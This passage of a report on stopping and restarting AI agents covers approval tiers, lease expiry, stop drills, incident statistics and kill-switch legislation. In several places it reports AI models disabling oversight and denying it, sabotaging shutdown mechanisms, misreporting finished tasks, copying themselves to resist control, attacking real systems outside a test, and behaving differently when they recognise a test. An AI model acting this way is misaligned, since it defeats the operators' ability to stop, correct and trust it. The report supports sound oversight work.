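The operator also needs a second route, such as the cloud provider's administration page or the phone number of someone who can disconnect the machine. But an emergency account that nobody uses for a year is attractive to attackers, and its owner may forget the password. Organisations have to protect, monitor and test each extra route as they do the first, so most are probably better off with two routes they maintain well than with five they neglect.

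### Many may pause, few may restart

These risks call for opposite design choices. A stop should be easy to trigger because the person who first sees a problem may be junior, off duty or in a hurry, but every check that keeps out an impostor also slows that person down. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator because stopping it quickly matters more than preventing misuse. An agent's operator can't open every command to anyone, since a stranger on the internet could then issue it.

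The usual compromise is to make a command easier to give when its effects are easier to reverse. The table shows how an organisation might apply this to the conference agent.

| Command | Who may give it | Approval | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | Anyone who works with the agent, and the monitor | None beyond an ordinary login | A short delay |
| Pause every agent | On-call operators | None, but the system alerts a manager | A delay to all the agents' work |
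| Terminate a run | Trained operators | A stronger login, with a review afterwards | Unfinished work and unknown outcomes |
| Compensate | Trained operators | A second person, above a set amount | Lost money or bookings |
| Restart | A named manager and an operator | Both, after somebody has found the cause | The original harm may resume |

Restarting an agent needs the strictest approval of any override action, because delay usually does the least harm there and a mistaken restart may repeat the harm that led to the stop. The person who approves the restart should not be someone whose deadline depends on it. Strict approval also limits an attacker who has stolen one operator's key, who could cause a nuisance by stopping agents but couldn't restart a compromised one.

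The scheme needs exceptions. If only one trained operator is awake and an attacker controls the agent, that operator should be able to act alone to terminate the agent and explain later. Some agents also cannot pause safely, just as the train at Lac-Mégantic could not safely shut off its engine because its brakes needed the engine running. For those agents, the pause button should start a prepared shutdown, and fewer people should have access to the button.

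### Leases

A stop command can't work if it never arrives. A lease avoids this problem because the agent's permission expires after a short time unless the override channel renews it. The agent therefore loses permission whether the operator deliberately stops renewing the lease or loses the connection. Liu and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee delivery of a revocation to an unreachable gateway. With a lease, the gateway doesn't need to receive one, because it rejects requests once the expiry time passes.

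The difficulty is that a lost renewal looks the same as a deliberate stop. Suppose the channel renews a lease every 30 seconds, which is 2,880 times a day, and each renewal has a chance of 0.001 of failing, independently of the others. If the agent stops after m missed renewals in a row, then approximately

false stops per day = 2,880 × 0.001^m

longest delay before a real stop = 30 × m seconds

| Missed renewals before the agent stops | False stops | Longest delay |
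|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 a day | 30 seconds |
| 2 | One in about 347 days | 60 seconds |
| 3 | One in about 950 years | 90 seconds |

If each agent stopped after one missed renewal, an organisation running 100 agents would have about 288 false stops a day, which most organisations would not tolerate. Requiring three misses almost eliminates false stops, but an agent may then continue for 90 seconds after the operator stops renewing the lease. At five actions a second, it could take 450 actions in that time.

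Renewing more often seems to solve both problems. With a renewal every ten seconds and three permitted misses, the longest delay falls to 30 seconds, and the same arithmetic gives about one false stop every 317 years.

But real failures are not independent. If the renewal server goes down for five minutes, ten renewals in a row fail, and every agent that depends on it stops at the same time. Suppose the chance of a first miss is still 0.001, but after any miss the next renewal has a 50% chance of failing. With renewals every 30 seconds, a quarter of the 2.9 first misses a day would become three misses in a row, causing about 0.72 false stops a day, or five a week, instead of one in 950 years. Renewals ten seconds apart are even more likely to fail together, so renewing more often may help much less than it would if failures were independent.

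An organisation should measure how long its outages last before it chooses the length of a lease. It can also run two renewal servers that don't share a network or power supply. When a lease expires, the agent should pause or move to a prepared safe state, so that a false stop does little harm. An attacker who brings down the renewal servers could still stop every agent at once, which may be acceptable for agents that handle conference bookings but not for those that handle a hospital's messages.

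Gateways and services must enforce credential expiry themselves, because a compromised agent could ignore its own clock. As Zhu and Wang note, neither expiry nor revocation cancels work that a supplier has already accepted.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that time limits work poorly for fast agents and proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If each renewal allowed the conference agent 20 actions, it could take at most 20 after its last renewal, however fast it worked. The limit would have to count a large payment differently from an email, or the agent could do a lot of damage without exceeding it.

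A lease can also keep renewing when nobody is supervising the agent. Many trains have a similar safeguard, a pedal that the driver must hold down to keep the train moving. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Some newer systems require the driver to release the pedal and press it again when a signal sounds. If a script renews an agent's lease, the renewals show only that the script is running. A lease meant to ensure that someone is supervising the agent should require that person to respond from time to time.

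### A stop drill

The organisation can find many of these faults by stopping a harmless run in the stand-down drill that Homeland Security News Wire recommends.

Zhu and Wang explain why a short check may mislead the operator. A queued job can still turn a provisional reservation into a real one, even after the operator has received a success message for the cancellation, revoked the agent's token and seen its process exit.

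In the tests, a late action that had already been scheduled still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one that withdrew the agent's authority centrally but did nothing at the receiving service. In both runs where the receiving service also had its own block, it rejected the late action. The block also held in one test with a restart and in another with an outdated process. The suite had 17 cases and used no real suppliers, so it tests the method's logic and not its reliability in practice.

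A drill for the conference agent might use a dummy venue, caterer and hotel, with test money. The operator starts a run, waits until it has made a payment, queued a job and started a sub-agent, and then orders a stop. The team then checks the following:

1. *Access has ended.* Send a harmless request through every gateway with every credential the run held. All of them should fail.
2. *Queued work is dead.* Search the queues for the run's identifier. Then wait until after the last scheduled job was due, and look for new bookings in the dummy hotel's records.
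3. *Sub-agents have stopped.* Search every machine for the run's identifier, and check that the sub-agents are making no further calls to the model or to tools.
4. *Compensation is accounted for.* Mark each completed action as reversed, deliberately kept, or unresolved with a named person in charge.

The team should take its evidence from the receiving systems. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. Zhu and Wang's method also allows for a result other than success or failure. If a supplier can't show whether it still holds a job, the drill hasn't proved that the agent stopped, and waiting longer doesn't make the drill a pass. Their certificate doesn't cover compensation, so the fourth check needs its own evidence.

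A good drill also includes faults. The team can block one gateway's updates, as Liu and colleagues did, and see whether the screen still reports a complete stop. They can switch off the chat program and the main login server, then try to stop the agent by the second route. They can also have someone without authority send a stop command, and replay a genuine one from the day before, to check that the channel refuses both. One person can try to restart the agent without the second approval.

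The team should record the time between the stop order and the last effect that any dummy supplier received. The organisation should then use this measured time in its calculations instead of its guess for delivery time. The measured time may be much longer than the time the screen took to show "stopped".

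## Who may order a stop and who may allow a restart

An organisation's drill can test only its own controls, and other parties hold some of the controls over the conference agent. The model's developer can withdraw the model from one customer or from all of them, but it cannot tell whether a $4,000 deposit is going to the right venue. The deployer, here the organisation holding the conference, can stop the harness and revoke its own keys, but it cannot control the caterer's computers. A cloud provider can shut down the machine the agent runs on without knowing what the agent is doing. A government can order any of these parties to act, but it usually depends on them for the information and the means to intervene.

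The first person to notice an agent's mistake may be unable to stop it, such as an invitee who receives an email with the wrong date and can only reply. In Perez's example, an agent lets an oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The child can see the danger but has no permission to stop the agent, and the oven has no button that anyone could press. People who can stop an agent may lose money by doing so.

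After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The deployer of an AI agent could similarly give invitees and suppliers an address where they can recommend a stop to the operator on duty.

Somebody also has to answer the person who raises the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so. They saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

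### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a switch is only one part of a stop and that the rules for stopping any system must answer four questions. The table lists his answers for three systems.

| Question | Escalator | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | One train, with effects on others | Part of the system, while other parts may continue |
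| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers check it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure provider, each for its own part |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible danger | Conditions set out in rulebooks | Largely the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Passengers' and railway staff's | Developer's, deployer's and user's, with no legal means of combining them |

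Having the means and authority to stop a system does not make up for poor judgment about when to stop it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped a security test and had the authority to do so, but they judged that the alarm did not justify stopping it. Evidence about agents may also be unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which models secretly disabled their oversight and denied it when questioned.

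### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the other 1,213, he recorded what stopped the system or, if nothing did, what could have.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
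| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to make or compel it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |

About 80% of the incidents, 972 in all, involved no stop. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez still counted the incident as unstopped.

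COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is his example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges to it did not halt it, and nobody else had the job of stopping it. The Tesla crash described earlier was a problem of missing technology, because the car's cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

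Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off systems in 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32.

Two language models did the first round of classification. Claude, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, each coded every incident without seeing the other's answers. Perez measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

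kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system. Because most incidents involved no stop, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63%, so kappa was only 0.46. In 60% of incidents, they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible, with a kappa of 0.32.

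This agreement is modest, especially on feasibility, and the division between missing law and missing technology depends on feasibility. Perez settled the disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided those involving agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The main results held when he used only the incidents on which the models had agreed.

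The 80% figure probably overstates how often harmful AI goes unstopped, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to make the news. The figure of 506 depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content that spreads through online platforms. He counted these cases as lacking a legal remedy, but no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance either, and someone who gave that more weight would move many of them to the technical group.

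The pattern reverses for agents. Perez classed 120 of the incidents as involving systems that act over several steps with limited supervision. In 35 of these, a stop was possible but absent, and 30 lacked a technical element while five lacked a legal one. However, 15 of the 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, too few to support a conclusion about agents like the one arranging the conference. Revoking a payment key is also technically much easier than building a car that recognises every obstacle.

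Perez's totals also imply that, in these 120 incidents, an available stop went unused more often than a stop was unavailable. Something stopped the system in 38 incidents, and no stop was available in 35. In the remaining 47, someone could have stopped the system but did not.

Publicity may encourage people to use stop controls that would otherwise go unused. After the death on the escalator in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. In July 2026, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and someone used the stop within about two minutes. One case cannot show that the campaign was the reason, but reminding people that a control exists takes little effort.

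### What the EU AI Act requires

The "stop button" mentioned at the start comes from Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants but probably not an agent that books venues. The provider, which supplies the system, must build it so that a human overseer can halt it in a safe state. The deployer must make sure someone oversees the system, and under Article 26(5) must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

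The Act does not specify who within an organisation may order the halt, what evidence and expertise they need, or what conditions must be met before the system is restarted. Perez points out that no public authority may operate the built-in stop. National authorities have separate powers over products on the market, and can require a company, within 15 working days at most, to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. That is far too long for an agent that takes five actions a second, though it may be a sensible deadline for repairing a product.

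The stop-button rule is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Other laws and principles

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of these, the EU AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The others mostly let authorities suspend a service.

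In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution is set up to use it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. The United Kingdom has no binding AI statute, so the NCSC's guidance on halting agents is advisory.

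The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats stopping as a shared technical responsibility. A companion report on agents lists interruptibility as one of ten principles, which also include traceable identity and human oversight. It divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make agents reliable alone. The consensus also makes preparing society for failures a separate research area. This resembles Perez's proposal that the law should plan for stops that fail or come too late, but the consensus creates no legal duties.

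### Bills in the US Congress

According to Perez, no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. He also finds no provision on stopping AI systems in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create such a power. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. The Act would not cover the conference organisers, but it might cover the developer of their model.

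These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup.

If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the department could order the company to take proportionate action. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would check by audit or inspection. The penalty for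 breaking these emergency rules could be up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that asked at the last hour could therefore remain under the order for a week before the department's review ended. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart.

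The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they started, but they attacked real systems outside it. The published text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, names the sponsors as Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. Congress had not enacted it by 4 October, the date of Perez's latest version.

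The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and his co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network, verifying who runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and use, while the standards would be guidance for everyone else. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the proposal on 3 September, and *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says it was introduced on 9 September. The bill addresses the operator's practical problem more directly than the AI Kill Switch Act does, because an organisation cannot revoke the access of an agent it doesn't know about.

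Operators and governments can't act on an incident that nobody reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a separate bill from Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would also require developers to report safety incidents.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

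The US government has already caused one large stop without any of these laws. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the order described earlier, which barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. An agent running on either model would have lost access to the model partway through its task, and its operator would have had no say in how long the grace period lasted.

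The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed about the evidence and about who should judge it. The order was not published, and its legal basis is unclear. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

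The models returned in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, began restoring access to Fable on 30 June and made it available worldwide on 1 July. Perez thinks most rules on stopping AI neglect this kind of conditional return. But other bypasses may still exist, and a company can avoid an over-broad withdrawal only if it has already built narrower controls.

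### Should shutdown powers be mandatory?

The debate combines two proposals that need to be judged separately. One would require companies to have working stop controls, and the other would let a government order companies to use them.

The first, a legal duty to be able to shut a system down, is easier to defend. Ted Lieu's office quotes a supporter who points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. Another supporter argues that companies with reliable controls will be able to release products faster and in higher-stakes markets. Perez finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or withholding models, but do not provide for halting one that is already running. A legal duty would also keep a careful company from losing business to a competitor that saves money by omitting the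 controls.

The argument for government orders is that a company may hesitate to stop a profitable service, or may judge the evidence too generously. A government can also consider people who have no contract with the company. Perez would go further than the AI Kill Switch Act by giving public authorities emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services, along with access to the evidence they need.

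TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on the model. The deepwater drilling ban after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how lasting such effects can be. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs disappeared, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The reply to this concern is that governments should prefer narrow orders and companies should prepare backups. The AI Kill Switch Act includes both ideas, but mainly as matters for the Secretary to consider. A backup model may behave differently, so deployers would have to test it with their agents beforehand.

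A government might also abuse the power, for example to punish a company it dislikes. Supporters can answer that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a defined incident, require a report to Congress and let the company go to court. The Act would also leave the controls with the company, so officials could not switch off a model themselves. But court review has limits. A judge blocked the drilling ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not breach the judge's order.

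An expiry date on orders issued under the AI Kill Switch Act would be a better safeguard than the bill's appeal process alone. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order lasting at most 60 days when going to court is impractical. Congress could add a similar limit to the bill and require the department to publish its reasons when it renews an order, leaving out details that would help attackers.

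Axios and others point out that a powerful system has no single switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that models may resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the control. Perez cites tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were contrived, but in a set of realistic, harmless scenarios this kind of misbehaviour still occurred in about 16% of cases, too often for an operator to rely on the model's cooperation.

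These tests don't weaken the case for requiring controls outside the model. The objection is stronger for a system that has already copied itself to computers its developer does not control. An order to the developer would not stop those copies, so the authorities would have to find them and reach whoever runs the machines. A law can require preparation for this but can't guarantee that the stop will work.

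A duty to build and test stop controls is easier to justify than a broad government power to order shutdowns. It would help in the ordinary failures that a company wants to stop, and it carries little risk of political abuse. An emergency shutdown power is also reasonable for the largest systems if each order is narrow and temporary and the government gives its reasons.

### Conditions for a restart

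Aviation has a much clearer procedure for bringing a stopped system back. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The agency lifted the ban 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software. Before flying again, every aircraft needed the corrections the agency had specified, and pilots needed new training.

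Under the grounding order, the airlines had to show that the danger was gone before they could fly the aircraft again. The order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. This is a good rule for agents too, because a fixed date encourages people to restart an agent that is still faulty, and a full investigation may take months longer than the repair.

Organisations could adapt it as follows. Before the conference agent runs again, somebody who does not depend on the conference deadline should have evidence that

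- the repair prevents the original failure in a test that reproduces it
- no queued job or sub-agent from the old run remains
- every unknown outcome has an answer or a named person in charge of it
- the stop controls have passed a drill since the repair.

The agent should then return in stages, as Fable and Mythos did. It might draft emails for a week without permission to send them, then send them with approval, and regain access to payments last. The approver should decide beforehand which results would trigger another stop.

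The comparison with aircraft is weaker for the first condition. Engineers can correct a faulty part in every aircraft of a type, but a language model may make a mistake once and not repeat it in a test. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models can recognise some tests and behave differently in them. If nobody can reproduce the failure, the organisation should remove the agent's ability to cause the same harm. For example, the conference agent could restart without the payment key, and a member of staff could pay the deposits.

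Regulators sometimes use restrictions like this instead of a complete stop. In 2023, a US recall of about two million Teslas was a software update that added warnings and limits to Autosteer, and the cars stayed on the road. A restriction avoids disruption, but it is suitable only when the remaining danger is acceptable while people assess whether the restriction works.

### Who pays for compensation

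The AI Kill Switch Act would not settle who pays for losses such as the conference organisers' $200 or the invitees' travel costs. It would penalise companies that break its rules, but it does not provide compensation for people harmed by an incident or businesses that lose a service during a shutdown.

A separate Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product-liability claims against AI companies when those systems cause harm, according to Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill's text, *S. 2937* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers. This division matters for agents because the model, the harness or the instructions could each cause the same wrong payment.

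Until a law settles the question, the parties can divide the costs by contract, and it makes sense for each to pay for the part it controls. If the organisation told the agent to book the wrong week, it should bear the loss. If it ordered a stop and the vendor's harness kept sending payments, the vendor should pay for those made after the order. If the caterer confirmed a cancellation and delivered the food anyway, the caterer should not charge for it. The log of requests, replies and stop commands would serve as evidence, which is another reason to store it where neither the agent nor any one party can alter it.

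The operator should not become what automation researchers call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they do not really control. Operators who fear being held liable for a mistaken stop will also hesitate over a necessary one. London's railway byelaws penalise people who use an emergency system without reasonable cause, which allows for honest mistakes. An organisation can adopt the same standard for its staff and cover the cost of any stop they order in good faith.

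It should also reimburse the invitees promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The invitees have no contract with the model's developer and cannot find out which part of the system sent them the wrong email.
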